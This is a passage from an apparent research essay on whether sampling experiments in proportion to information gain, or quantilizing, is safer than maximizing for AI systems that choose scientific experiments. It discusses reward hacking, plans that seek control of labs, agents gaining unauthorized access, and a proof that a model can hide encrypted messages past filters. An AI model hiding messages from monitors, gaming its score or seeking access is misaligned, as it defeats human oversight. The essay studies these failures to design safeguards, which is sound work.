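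Another obstacle is practical, since it may not be clear how to train a quantilizer. A writer on risk-averse AI, replying to a reader on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, calls quantilizers a cool idea but says that training one is an open problem.

### Harm that ordinary experiments already cause

The guarantee limits harm to a multiple of the base's harm, so it is weak if the base is already harmful. Suppose the base consists of approved drug trials, and 1 in 1,000 of them seriously injures a volunteer. A proportional sampler with a ratio of 9.5 could then cause an injury in as many as 1 trial in 105, and a 0.01-quantilizer in as many as 1 in 10, and neither limit would satisfy an ethics committee.

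People accept the injuries in real trials because the trials have benefits, some of which are also missing from the score. For instance, a volunteer in a cancer trial may live longer because of the treatment, which adds nothing to the information gain. The quantilizer's guarantee covers the hidden harms but not the loss of hidden benefits. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

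Suppose half of the base's trials help their volunteers by 10 units, the other half harm them by 10 units, and the score counts neither effect. The base's average hidden value is zero, so it looks harmless. If the harmful trials are more informative, a 0.5-quantilizer runs only those, and its average hidden value is −10.

Carey worked out how the best guarantee depends on whether hidden benefits and harms are limited. If hidden benefits have an upper limit, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or copying the base distribution. If neither has a limit, only copying the base distribution exactly gives any guarantee.

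A lab can avoid some of this trouble by counting only harms, because the 1/q bound always holds for a quantity that is never negative, such as a count of injuries. The lab then needs a base distribution whose total harm is low even before subtracting benefits. Approved chemistry experiments behind a safety screen might qualify, but first human trials of a new drug probably wouldn't.

### When the assumptions hold

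**The guarantee depends on someone knowing that the base is safe.** If a lab ran n experiments from the base without an accident, it could be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3/n. To keep a proportional sampler with a ratio of 9.5 below one accident in a million, the base's rate must be below about one in 9.5 million, and showing that would take nearly 30 million accident-free experiments. In practice, reviewers would judge the protocols instead, and they would miss hazards nobody has thought of. The bound still has some value because it limits how much the sampler can magnify the risk from whatever they miss.

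The bound covers the expected harm of one draw, so it applies only to harm caused by a single experiment. Multiplying it by the number of draws can understate the risk if two experiments are harmless separately but dangerous together, or if the harm comes from the pattern of choices over many rounds.

**The hidden part has to behave as the theorem assumes.** Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the system had to drive a car out of a valley but was scored for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game where trapping the ball between two bumpers earned points that the designer didn't want. The base for each task was a set of between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games.

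Systems trained to maximize the score exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true goal each time. However, the quantilizers rarely beat plain imitation of the human players. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the theorem.

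The safety bound applies to the intended distribution, which a trained GFlowNet only approximates. If the network is wrong on 1% of its draws, the proof doesn't limit which experiments it picks in those cases, and those draws could all be the same dangerous experiment.

A lab can avoid this error with the older method, rejection sampling, which draws candidates from γ and keeps each with probability s(x) divided by the highest possible score. The accepted candidates follow the proportional distribution exactly, and the base proposed every one of them. The average number of draws per accepted candidate is the highest possible score divided by the mean score, the same factor as in the safety bound. When that factor is huge, the lab would need a trained GFlowNet instead, but the bound then offers little protection anyway.

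## Does a single proportional draw avoid extreme and manipulative experiments?

A single proportional draw usually avoids extreme and manipulative experiments if they are rare and nobody raises the exponent on the scores. If extreme experiments are common, or if designers raise the exponent, a single draw will often pick one, even with a perfect sampler.

### What one draw gains

On the example menu, the maximizer always runs the extreme experiment, while the proportional sampler runs it about once in 105 draws. A wrong score also affects the sampler less. If an estimator scores one ordinary experiment at 2 bits instead of 0.1, the maximizer runs that experiment every time and gains almost no information. The sampler runs it in 1.9% of draws, up from 0.1%.

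A single proportional draw is unlikely to pick one extreme experiment because the other 999 candidates have a combined score about 104 times as high.

### When extreme experiments are common

In the table, extreme experiments worth 1 bit replace some of the ordinary ones on the example menu. The 10 good experiments stay.

| Extreme experiments out of 1,000 | Uniform draw is extreme | Proportional draw is extreme |
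|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.95% |
| 10 | 1% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 10% | 52% |
| 500 | 50% | 90% |

The bound on selection ratios still holds in the last row, where no experiment is more than 1.8 times as likely as under a uniform draw. But half of the uniform draws are already extreme, so the bound does little to prevent extreme draws there.

The same effect appears in the drug trial, where the dose is continuous. If the menu spreads doses evenly from 0 to 100, about 59% of proportional draws fall in the upper half. Only 0.2% fall at or below a dose of 2, which was roughly the best dose when the pharmacologist divided the information by the dose.

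A menu written by human experts probably looks like the first row of the table, while a generator that combines settings freely is probably closer to the last. Suppose an experiment has 16 settings with ten choices each. If nine of the ten choices are normal practice for every setting, 81% of all combinations have at least one abnormal setting. If only three are normal, fewer than one combination in 200 million is normal in every setting.

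A guardrail is also less effective when there are many extreme experiments. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond the Proxy* that making some candidates unreachable for a GFlowNet doesn't change the relative odds of the rest. Their goal was more efficient training, but the result also applies to a guardrail that blocks dangerous proposals and draws again. If the candidates include 500 extreme experiments, a guardrail that catches 95% of them leaves 25, which together get 32% of the draws, and a single remaining one would still get 1.8%.

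### The odds depend on how the score is written

Scores that rank the candidates the same way lead a maximizer to the same choice, but they can give a proportional sampler different probabilities because it uses the values of the scores. In the drug trial, a larger dose always gives the pharmacologist a more precise estimate, and there are several reasonable ways to score that precision. Each of the following scores makes the maximizer choose a dose of 100.

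| Score for dose d | Formula | Proportional draws above dose 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed | 1 − 1/(1 + d²) | 51% |
| Expected information gain | ½ log₂(1 + d²) | 59% |
| How many times narrower the uncertainty becomes | √(1 + d²) | 75% |
| Precision after the trial | 1 + d² | 87% |

The third score is 2 raised to the power of the second, so exponentiating the information gain increases the share above dose 50 from 59% to 75%.

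Shifting every score by the same amount also changes the chance of drawing the extreme experiment. On the example menu, adding one bit to each score lowers that chance from 0.95% to 0.18%. If the designer instead subtracts 0.09 bit from each score to account for a fixed amount of lab time, the chance rises to 6.1%, because the subtraction removes most of the ordinary experiments' weight.

Exponential scores are common because a softmax is the solution whenever developers penalize divergence from a base model. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this to image generators. If two images are equally likely under the base model, their odds depend only on the difference between their rewards. If the reward model wrongly prefers the worse image, the optimal generator produces that image more often, even though it samples images instead of always choosing the one with the highest reward.

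Under exponential weighting, adding a constant to every score leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every score by a constant changes them. The reverse is true of the ordinary proportional rule. Overestimating an experiment's information gain as 1 bit instead of 0.1 multiplies its weight by 10 under the proportional rule, and by 512 if the weight is 2 raised to ten times the score.

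**Near-duplicates count separately.** Suppose the extreme experiment on the example menu is a reaction at some temperature from 300 to 399 °C. The chance of drawing it depends on how the menu divides that range, even though the chemistry is the same. It is 0.95% if the menu lists the whole range as one entry, 49% if it lists each degree separately, and 91% if it lists each tenth of a degree.

A base distribution can solve this problem. If it gives the whole range a probability of 1 in 1,000 and splits that among the entries, the chance of drawing from the range stays at 0.95% however many entries it has. A plain GFlowNet has no such distribution, so the choice of building blocks and step sizes partly determines how often it proposes extreme experiments.

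### Raising the exponent brings the pressure back

Practitioners rarely leave the exponent at 1. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) reports that exponents from 3 to 10 are common. On the example menu, an exponent of 3 already gives the extreme experiment 31% of the draws.

The reason is that good candidates are rare. Shen and colleagues note that molecules that bind ten times as tightly can be more than 1,000 times rarer. If they are 1,000 times rarer, the tight binders as a group get 1% as many draws as the weak ones at an exponent of 1. At an exponent of 3, the two groups get equal shares, because 10³ is 1,000.

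*QGFN* (2024) gives an example in which a million molecules score 0.9 and a dozen score 1. A proportional sampler draws one of the dozen about once in 75,000 tries. To draw them half the time, it would have to raise the scores to a power of about 108. This is a defect for a chemist who wants the best molecules. For someone worried about extreme experiments, it helps if the dozen are dangerous, but if the million are dangerous, nearly every draw will be too.

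According to *QGFN*, raising the exponent often makes training numerically unstable. It also makes the network explore fewer middling candidates, so the samples can collapse onto a few types. *QGFN* therefore adds a second network that predicts the average score that follows each step. In the simplest version, the sampler takes the step with the highest prediction with probability p, and otherwise follows the GFlowNet.

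For example, one door might lead to 100 rooms worth 1 each and another to a single room worth 100. The GFlowNet picks each door half the time, because both totals are 100. With p at 0.5, it picks the second door 75% of the time. On a molecule task, versions of this method raised the average score from 0.78 to between 0.95 and 0.97, while the molecules stayed about as varied.

This method matters for safety because users can change p without retraining. If the example menu is a single choice among 1,000, setting p to 0.1 raises the chance of the extreme experiment from 0.95% to 10.9%. A reviewer who tested the sampler at p = 0 would not have seen this increase, even though the GFlowNet's weights are the same.

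Real samplers sometimes draw extreme experiments less often than exact proportional sampling would. Shen and colleagues found that a main difficulty in training GFlowNets is getting them to draw fewer low-scoring objects. They cite an early molecule sampler whose log probabilities rose by only 0.58 for each unit of log score, where a perfect sampler's would rise by 1. A sampler like that would draw the extreme experiment on the example menu about 0.37% of the time. But Shen and colleagues propose correcting this fault by training more often on high-scoring objects. Undertraining is not a reliable safety measure, because the field is working to remove it.

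### Any positive score can come up

Proportional sampling is more dangerous than maximizing when a dangerous experiment would yield little information. If one of the ordinary experiments would cause a catastrophe, the maximizer never picks it, because another experiment scores higher, but the proportional sampler picks it about once in 1,050 draws.

Cohen and colleagues recall that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out. If his chance of flying is one in a million, the jump would yield about 0.00002 bit, because the answer is almost certainly no. Added to the example menu, it would come up about once in 5 million draws. But if a generator could compose a million different bad ideas, each with the same tiny score, 17% of its draws would be bad ideas.

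The score can even be higher for a more dangerous experiment when the danger is one of the unknowns. Mixing two chemicals yields 0.08 bit about whether they explode if the chemist is 99% sure they won't, but a full bit if the chemist thinks the odds are even.

The theorem that sufficiently curious agents end up destroyed or incapacitated also depends on the agent never ruling anything out, which makes it retry every plan forever. If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

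A proportional sampler isn't an agent of this kind, and one draw is very different from an endless series of them. But, as Cohen and colleagues point out, much research on reinforcement learning assumes an agent can always get back to where it was. A small chance of trying anything at all is harmless under that assumption, but not in a laboratory, where some mistakes can't be undone.

The usual GFlowNet loss requires positive scores, so a developer can't block a forbidden experiment by scoring it zero. The developer has to remove the steps that lead to it or filter the proposals afterwards.

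### When the scores are wrong

The harm errors do depends on how large the rare ones get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows (for example, as 1/t²).

They proved that with heavy-tailed errors, a system can raise its average score without limit while staying arbitrarily close to its base model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the scores themselves follow the 1/t² rule. If the system raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 1,000, its average score goes up by about 2 and the divergence is about 0.006 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million from one in a trillion to one in a million gives about the same gain with a divergence of only about 0.00001 nats. If the enormous scores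 are errors, the system scores higher but is no more useful than the base model.

Kwa and colleagues found the same failure in a system that picks at random among options above a score threshold, which they suggest as a model of a satisficer. As the threshold rises, the average true value of its choices falls back to that of an option picked without regard to score. This result is also relevant to quantilizers, since keeping the top fraction q of a base distribution amounts to setting a threshold.

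Proportional sampling handles scoring errors better than maximizing does, according to a short calculation that isn't in the paper. Suppose each score is the true information gain plus an independent, non-negative error. When the list of candidate experiments is very long, the average true gain of the sampled experiments depends on the average size of the errors, not on how large the rare ones get. If the average error is modest, the loss of true gain is modest too.

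Raising the scores to a power before sampling can remove this advantage. If scores exceed t with probability 1/t² and the sampler cubes them, the highest-scoring candidate gets at least a third of the draws on average, however many candidates there are. With the fourth power, it gets at least half. Exponential weights are worse, because the average weight is infinite for any heavy-tailed score, and a few candidates dominate.

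If information gain has a ceiling, a lab can cut off any estimate above it, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. They also tested two reward models for language and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They proved that stronger optimization raises the true value when errors are light-tailed and independent of that value.

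### Learned scores in practice

Even bounded errors in the proxy can ruin a search, because a GFlowNet reproduces them. In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a proxy on 1,024 short DNA sequences that were similar to one another, then compared its predictions with the measured values for all 65,536 possible sequences. The predictions were accurate near the training data and became steadily less reliable further away.

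Kim and colleagues aim to reduce reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a score, by keeping the search close to known sequences. Their method takes a high-scoring known sequence, blanks out a random fraction of its letters, and has the GFlowNet fill in the gaps. On two difficult versions of a task to design a fluorescent protein 238 letters long, the plain GFlowNet's best sequences had median scores of 0.21 and 0.09. When the method blanked out about 1% of the letters, the medians were 1.06 and 0.86.

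"Exploitation" may be too strong a word for what a proportional sampler does here. About 10 million sequences differ from a given protein of this length by at most two letters, out of roughly 10³⁰⁹ possible sequences. A sampler that starts from scratch will therefore land far from the data almost every time, even if it doesn't seek out the proxy's mistakes. The scores also included a bonus for uncertainty, which pushes the search toward unfamiliar sequences much as information gain does. The benchmark was also deliberately hard. On an antimicrobial peptide design task, the plain GFlowNet averaged 0.919 and the cautious version 0.938.

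Reward exploitation is clearer in image generators. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a generator rewarded for legible text learned to make noisy, unrealistic pictures with easy-to-read text. That system used reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the base model, so it was closer to a softmax than to a proportional sampler.

He and colleagues prevented the problem by applying the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the main reward model rated suspiciously higher than two other models did. A lab could similarly train several information-gain estimators and send experiments to a human when the estimators disagree. This wouldn't catch a mistake they all share, such as assuming that a drug's effect stays linear at any dose.

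### Manipulative experiments

Random draws are arguably safe from manipulation, because influencing people usually takes careful design and few of the possible designs work. Suppose one questionnaire in a million would manipulate the people who answer it, and a flawed score gives each of these 1 bit instead of the usual 0.1. The maximizer always picks a manipulative questionnaire, while the proportional sampler picks one about once in 100,000 draws. The high score raises the sampler's chance of picking one only tenfold.

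But the sampler still draws manipulative experiments more often the higher they score, and their share of the draws grows quickly with the exponent. At an exponent of 4, the manipulative questionnaires get about 1% of the draws, at 6 they get half, and at 10 they get 99.99%. A lab that raises the exponent to find rare, excellent experiments will also draw more of the rare, manipulative ones, unless the score distinguishes between them.

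Proportional sampling doesn't guarantee that manipulative experiments will be rare either. In the referendum example, a poll scored 0.28 bits and a leaflet campaign 0.71 bits when the score was current uncertainty minus uncertainty afterwards. If these are the only two options, the sampler runs the campaign 72% of the time. With 20 kinds of poll and one campaign, that falls to 11%, but with 20 kinds of each it is 72% again.

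Milder forms of influence may be the most common. Suppose half of the candidate questionnaires are neutral and score 0.5 bit. The other half use slightly leading questions that push people toward firm answers, and a flawed score rates them at 0.6 bit. The sampler picks a leading questionnaire 55% of the time. That is much better than the maximizer, which always picks one, but choosing uniformly at random would do so only half the time.

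Calculating the starting uncertainty with the campaign already under way works for both rules, since neither ever picks an experiment that scores zero.

### Matching a distribution or maximizing a reward

People on AI safety forums have debated, mostly for language models, whether matching a distribution is safer than maximizing a reward. One argument for matching is that maximizing concentrates a model on a handful of top-scoring outputs, including bizarre ones the designers never intended, whereas matching preserves the variety in what the model has learned. The opposing argument is that a distribution with many peaks gives some probability to many more of the bizarre outputs near those peaks. Both arguments are right, but for different sets of options. Matching is safer when there are a few bizarre options among many good ones, but neither rule is safer when there are thousands of bizarre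 ones.

A designer can also make a GFlowNet behave almost like a reward maximizer by shrinking its bonus for randomness, so the two camps are less sharply divided than they appear in the debate.

Another forum argument is that it matters how a system reaches a high score. Drawing about 10¹³ answers from a base model and keeping the best one applies roughly 30 nats of selection. Reinforcement learning with the same budget might find an answer that scores just as highly but that the base model would almost never produce. If honest high-scoring answers are 1,000 times as common as tricks under the base model, sampling will usually return an honest one, while maximizing the score does not favor honest answers over tricks. A skeptic replied that the best of 10¹³ draws isn't clearly safe either. For experiments, the original argument supports sampling from a base of approved protocols. It gives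 little support to a plain GFlowNet, whose base is every combination of its building blocks.

In *All of Tomek Korbak's Comments + Replies*, Korbak quotes a critic who thinks it is better to capture what people care about more accurately and then optimize that. The critic says staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack". Korbak replies that human text may already roughly match human preferences, so the reward model only has to be accurate on similar text.

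For choosing experiments, the critic's plan requires somebody to write every hazard into the score. Korbak's plan requires a score that is reliable near experiments people already run, which is a smaller task. Kim and colleagues' protein results give Korbak's plan some support, since a learned score that misled the GFlowNet across the whole space was useful within a few letters of known sequences. The drawback is that the search seldom finds anything far from what people have already tried.

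## Does the pressure return when the sampler is used repeatedly or its proposals are ranked?

Yes, the pressure returns. The low figures so far describe a single draw, but a lab draws many proposals, compares them, and combines them into longer programs. Each of these steps restores some of the pressure that random sampling removed. A lab that ranks enough proposals is in effect maximizing, even if it never changes the sampler.

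### The risk over many draws

If each draw has probability p of picking an extreme experiment, and the draws are independent, the chance of picking at least one in n draws is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On the example menu, p is 1 in 104.9. The chance is 9% over 10 draws, passes 50% at the 73rd and reaches 62% over 100. With a uniform sampler, it would be 9.5% over 100 draws.

How much repeated use matters depends on the kind of harm. In 100 draws, the maximizer runs the extreme experiment 100 times and the proportional sampler runs it about once on average. If each run exposes a technician to a little more solvent vapor, the proportional sampler does about a hundredth of the damage. If the first run would permanently contaminate a river, the advantage mostly disappears, because the proportional sampler has a 62% chance of causing the contamination within 100 draws and a 99% chance within 500.

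To keep the total risk over 100 draws below 1%, p must be below about 1 in 10,000. With the trusted base described earlier, p is about 1 in 10,400, which only just meets that target.

The formula assumes that p stays the same, but scores change with every result. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the lab has become 99% sure of one. An ordinary experiment is now worth about 0.004 bit, a good one 0.023 bit, and the extreme one, which always reveals the right answer, 0.081 bit. The extreme experiment used to be worth 10 times as much as an ordinary one and is now worth 20 times as much, so its chance per draw has doubled to 1.9%. The sampler uses only the ratios between scores, so it keeps proposing experiments even when none is worth much. A lab can avoid this by stopping when the highest score on the menu falls below a fixed value, such as 0.1 bit.

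### Running the best of several proposals

Generating a proposal takes almost no effort compared with running an experiment, so people will naturally ask for several and run the highest-scoring one. The lab then runs the top experiment on the menu whenever it appears among the n proposals, which again has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the results for the example menu.

| Proposals drawn | Lab runs an ordinary experiment | Lab runs a good one | Lab runs the extreme one |
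|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 4.8% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 74.5% | 20.8% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 51.8% | 17.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 38.1% | 61.6% |

Ranking 20 proposals raises the chance of running a good experiment from one in 20 to about one in two, but it also makes the extreme experiment 18 times as likely.

The earlier limit on best-of-n also applies when the proposals come from the proportional sampler, so choosing the top-ranked of n proposals multiplies the selection ratio by at most n. A single proportional draw is 9.5 times as likely as a uniform draw to pick the extreme experiment. The best of 20 proportional draws is 174 times as likely as a single uniform draw to pick it, close to the limit of 191.

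On this menu, ranking 20 proposals gives the extreme experiment about the same chance of being chosen as raising the exponent to 2.5 does. A reviewer who found an exponent of 1 in the code would miss this extra selection, because it happens after the sampler has finished.

The risk depends on how many proposals a lab draws, even if it runs only a few of them. A lab that runs 20 experiments, each the highest-scoring of five proposals, has a 62% chance of running the extreme one at least once, the same as if it ran all 100 proposals. If a program drew 1,000 proposals and sorted them by score, the extreme experiment would almost certainly be at the top of the list.

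Ranking also favors experiments whose scores are too high. In 1.9% of draws, the proportional sampler picked the ordinary experiment that was wrongly scored at 2 bits. If a lab draws 20 proposals and runs the one with the highest score, it runs that experiment 31% of the time.

### Sampling steps and sampling whole plans

A GFlowNet could build a program of experiments instead of a single experiment, and sample programs in proportion to the total information they provide. This would change which experiments are worth running.

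In the earlier example of persuading a safety committee, suppose the committee allows doses up to 10 and the pharmacologist has time for two actions. Two trials at dose 10 yield 3.8 bits in total. Persuading the committee to raise the limit and then running one trial at dose 100 yields 6.6 bits. A sampler that scores single steps never chooses to persuade the committee, but one that scores whole plans and chooses between only these two picks the persuasion plan 63% of the time.

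A first step can also gain probability just by leading to more options. In a GFlowNet, the flow through a half-built plan equals the sum of the scores of all the plans that could follow from it. Suppose one first step leads to 10 possible follow-up experiments, and another, such as getting control of an automated lab, leads to 1,000. Even if all 1,010 resulting plans are equally informative, the sampler proposes getting control of the lab 99% of the time.

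Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found a similar tendency in many decision rules, including some that don't maximize anything. In their Pac-Man example, going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to either an apple or a cherry. Each goal that ranks death first can be turned into two others by swapping death's rank with the apple's or the cherry's, so most goals favor staying alive. A rule that ignores goals and picks one of the three endings at random also survives two times in three, while a rule that picks the first move at random would survive only half the time.

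Their theorem covers rules that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing the goal can redirect the choice toward the larger set of outcomes. It describes a tendency across most goals, so it doesn't prove that information gain in particular leads a system to collect access and resources. They call the step from keeping options open to taking power from people speculation. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe several recent incidents in which AI agents gained unauthorized access to real systems because it helped with their assigned tasks, though those agents weren't sampling plans in proportion to information gain.

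Sampling one step at a time has the opposite weakness, because the increases in probability at each step multiply. If every step can be 9.5 times as likely as under the base, a particular sequence of ten steps can be about 6 billion times as likely. Suppose ten purchases are harmless separately but together supply everything needed to make a toxin, and all ten appear in one in a trillion programs drawn from the base. If each purchase were the top-scoring choice when it came up, all ten could appear in about one in 170 programs sampled step by step. Sampling whole programs in proportion to their total score would keep the selection ratio for the complete sequence near 9.5, as long as the total is the sum of the step scores.

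MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the example menu shows one reason. Suppose a lab has 100 separate questions, each with its own copy of the menu, and a uniform base. The base yields about 10.5 bits in total. A 0.1-quantilizer yields 14.9 bits when applied to each choice, but only about 11.5 bits when applied to whole programs. High and low yields mostly average out over 100 experiments, so the top tenth of programs is only slightly better than the rest. Both quantilizers run an extreme experiment at least once in more than 60% of programs. Quantilizing whole programs is therefore worth the lost information only if the main danger comes from combinations of steps.

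Another version of quantilization compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in every situation. It assumes that each situation carries a fixed hidden harm, and that a trusted policy causes at most η units of hidden harm on average. A new policy then has a guaranteed value of

average reward − η × (largest ratio)

where the ratio compares how often the new policy and the trusted one end up in a given situation. If the future is discounted at a constant rate, the best policy of this kind can choose using only the current situation, and a computer can find it in an amount of time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

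This version limits access directly. If trusted labs have administrator control of their robots in one week out of 1,000, a maximum ratio of 10 limits a new policy to one week in 100, however many experiments that control would make possible. But the calculation requires a complete list of situations and the probabilities of moving between them, and those probabilities depend on experimental results the lab doesn't yet know. The guarantee also fails if the harm depends on how a situation was reached as well as on the situation itself.

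### Filtering the proposals

In the Scientist AI proposal, a guardrail checks each experiment before people run it. If the guardrail misses some dangerous experiments, ranking can remove much of the protection it provides. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 experiments on the menu are extreme and the guardrail misses 5 of them. A single draw from the approved experiments picks one of those 5 about 5% of the time. If the lab draws 20 approved proposals and runs the one with the highest score, it runs an extreme experiment 65% of the time.

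In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any language model, there is a second model, about equally fast, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model.

The proof relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible next word a probability, and random numbers decide which word comes next. Ball and colleagues construct a model that replaces the random numbers with an encrypted message that looks equally random. The output therefore reads like ordinary text, but someone with enough computing power could recover the encrypted message from it and decrypt it.

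The encryption uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but slow to solve. A standard puzzle asks for the remainder when r raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by n, the product of two large primes. Without the primes, the best known method is to start with r and square t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent to a much smaller number and get the answer quickly. Ball and colleagues make t so large that no filter can solve the puzzle if its running time is at most a polynomial in the model's.

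They apply this result to the Scientist AI proposal, where one system suggests experiments and a more powerful one checks them, and conclude that even the stronger checker may miss some dangerous outputs. They anticipate the objection that a Scientist AI would be trustworthy, unlike the malicious model in their proof, and answer that it would then be unclear why the second system is needed.

The best response is that a filter is useful even when the generator has no hidden aim. A generator that is only looking for information can still propose the sealed-tube run at 350 °C. A checker that knows about vapor pressure can catch this, and the proof gives no reason to doubt it.

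The theorem also has assumptions that a lab can avoid. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers would accept. More importantly, it uses a specially chosen definition of harm, under which an output is harmful when it contains a hidden puzzle. The filter can learn from examples of harmful outputs or an approximate description of the harm, but can't be told whether a new output is harmful. Real laboratory hazards are sometimes hard to predict, but the theorem doesn't show they are as hard to predict as encrypted messages.

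The hidden message also needs space. An experiment with 16 settings and ten choices for each contains about 53 bits, while a standard secure time-lock puzzle takes thousands. A generator that can only choose these settings can't fit a puzzle into them, though a generator that writes long protocols in free text might. A lab can also supply the random numbers itself and record the probabilities that the generator gives to each step. To force a particular message into the text, the generator would then have to give some steps unusually high probabilities, which an auditor could see. Ball and colleagues' conclusion applies only to filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't rule out checks like this one.

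Training can remove the motive for hiding anything. Bengio and colleagues' Predictor is not rewarded for consequences, and the experiment generator is rewarded for information, which hiding a message doesn't increase. This makes a malicious generator unlikely, but doesn't prove that training never produces one.

Ball and colleagues make two further points that these replies don't fully answer. First, weaknesses that look contrived on paper have caused real losses, such as a 2016 attack on smart contracts that took more than 60 million dollars. Second, they argue that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is. Medical researchers deal with this by starting at a tiny dose and raising it slowly, but some experiments, such as releasing an organism into the wild, can't be tried on a small scale first.

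Lu and Bengio recommend using the Predictor alongside ordinary software controls, independent verification, monitoring and human review, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If three checks each miss 5% of dangerous proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, about 1 dangerous proposal in 8,000 gets past all three. That could rise to nearly 1 in 20 if all three rely on the same incomplete safety data.

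### Keeping the pressure low

The simplest precaution is to cap the number of draws, counting every proposal that anyone ranks, reads or runs. On the example menu, a 1% limit on total risk allows one draw with a uniform base and about 100 with the trusted base. But a lab needs to know p to set the cap, and it usually can't know how many experiments are extreme without recognizing them first. The risk also accumulates across labs. If 100 labs each accept a 1% risk, the chance that at least one of them runs an extreme experiment is 63%.

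A lab can also fix the exponent at 1 and forbid anyone to change it. This blocks the easiest way to turn the sampler into a maximizer, but ranking 20 proposals or changing the score formula has a similar effect, so the lab would have to restrict those too. Researchers in a hurry would have a reason to push for exceptions.

A trusted base reduces the risk of every draw, but usually a model has to learn that base from records of what people did. Cohen and colleagues found a weakness in this approach when they studied AI agents that pursue a reward while staying close to a learned imitation of trusted people. In a new situation, the imitation is uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. Among these, simple actions get the most probability, because a good predictor gives more weight to simple explanations. The agent can therefore do something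 the people never would, even if it stays close to the imitation and the imitation is close to the people.

Cohen and colleagues proved that after an unprecedented event, an agent can switch to nearly maximizing its reward while its total divergence from the imitation stays within a fixed limit. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the goal and the event, and doesn't grow with how long the agent has been running. If those descriptions take 1,000 bits, an allowance of 0.01 bit per step is enough for the switch after 100,000 steps. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. In an experiment with a real language model, an agent trained this way did exploit the imitation's tendency not to rule out simple behavior. Cohen and colleagues describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

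A proportional sampler doesn't concentrate its allowed departure from the base in one large deviation, so the theorem applies to it only loosely. Still, it multiplies whatever probability the learned base gives to actions that the scientists would avoid, and research regularly produces unprecedented situations. Cohen and colleagues suggest a base that asks people for help when it is uncertain, and show that in theory this would avoid the problem. No practical version exists yet, and in a fast-moving field it might ask for help nearly all the time.

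Finally, people can choose among the proposals on grounds other than the score, such as cost, safety or whether the lab has the equipment. If they pick one of 20 proposals without regard to its information gain, the chance of running the extreme experiment goes back to 0.95%, and it falls further if they recognize the danger. But a decisive experiment looks attractive to scientists even when they can't see its score. If reviewers are five times as likely to choose the extreme proposal as any other on the list, they run it about 4% of the time.

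## How much information does proportional sampling give up in theory?

On the example menu, proportional sampling gives up about 87% of the information the maximizer would get and does only slightly better than a uniform draw. A quantilizer with the same worst-case guarantee gets more information. The loss is smaller when a lab picks many experiments at once. When the scores are wrong, a maximizer can lose far more than the proportional sampler.

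### The expected score of one draw

Multiplying each candidate's probability, s(x) / Σ s(x′), by its score and adding up gives the average score of a proportional draw:

expected score = Σ s(x)² / Σ s(x) = (mean squared score) / (mean score)

If the sampler has a base distribution, both means are taken under it. On the example menu, the squared scores sum to 9.89 + 2.5 + 1 = 13.39 and the scores sum to 104.9. Dividing the first sum by the second shows that a proportional draw yields 0.128 bit on average, compared with 0.105 bit for a uniform draw and 1 bit for the maximizer's choice.

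The formula can also be written as

expected score = mean score × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. On the example menu CV² is 0.22, so proportional sampling beats a uniform draw by 22%. If all the scores are nearly equal, it gains almost nothing.

The same formula appears in work on training AI models. Developers often collect many attempts at a task, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Among actions tried equally often, one that succeeds twice as often appears twice as often in the successes. The new model therefore picks each action in proportion to its old probability times its success rate, which is proportional sampling with the success rate as the score. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that the relative improvement in a single decision equals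 CV², and that both equal the chi-squared divergence between the new model and the old one. In Russo's example, the model starts with an even split between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. The method raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option.

Russo therefore describes the method as cautious, because when it fails, it barely changes anything. This means a lab's proportional sampler can't improve much on its base without also moving far from it.

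The sampler can come close to the maximum if most candidates score well. In the drug trial with doses spread evenly from 0 to 100, a proportional draw yields about 5.6 bits, compared with 6.6 for the maximizer. But a uniform draw already yields 5.2 bits, because most of those doses are very high. The sampler loses little because it usually picks a dose so high that a toxicologist would reject it.

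### Recovering the information by raising the exponent

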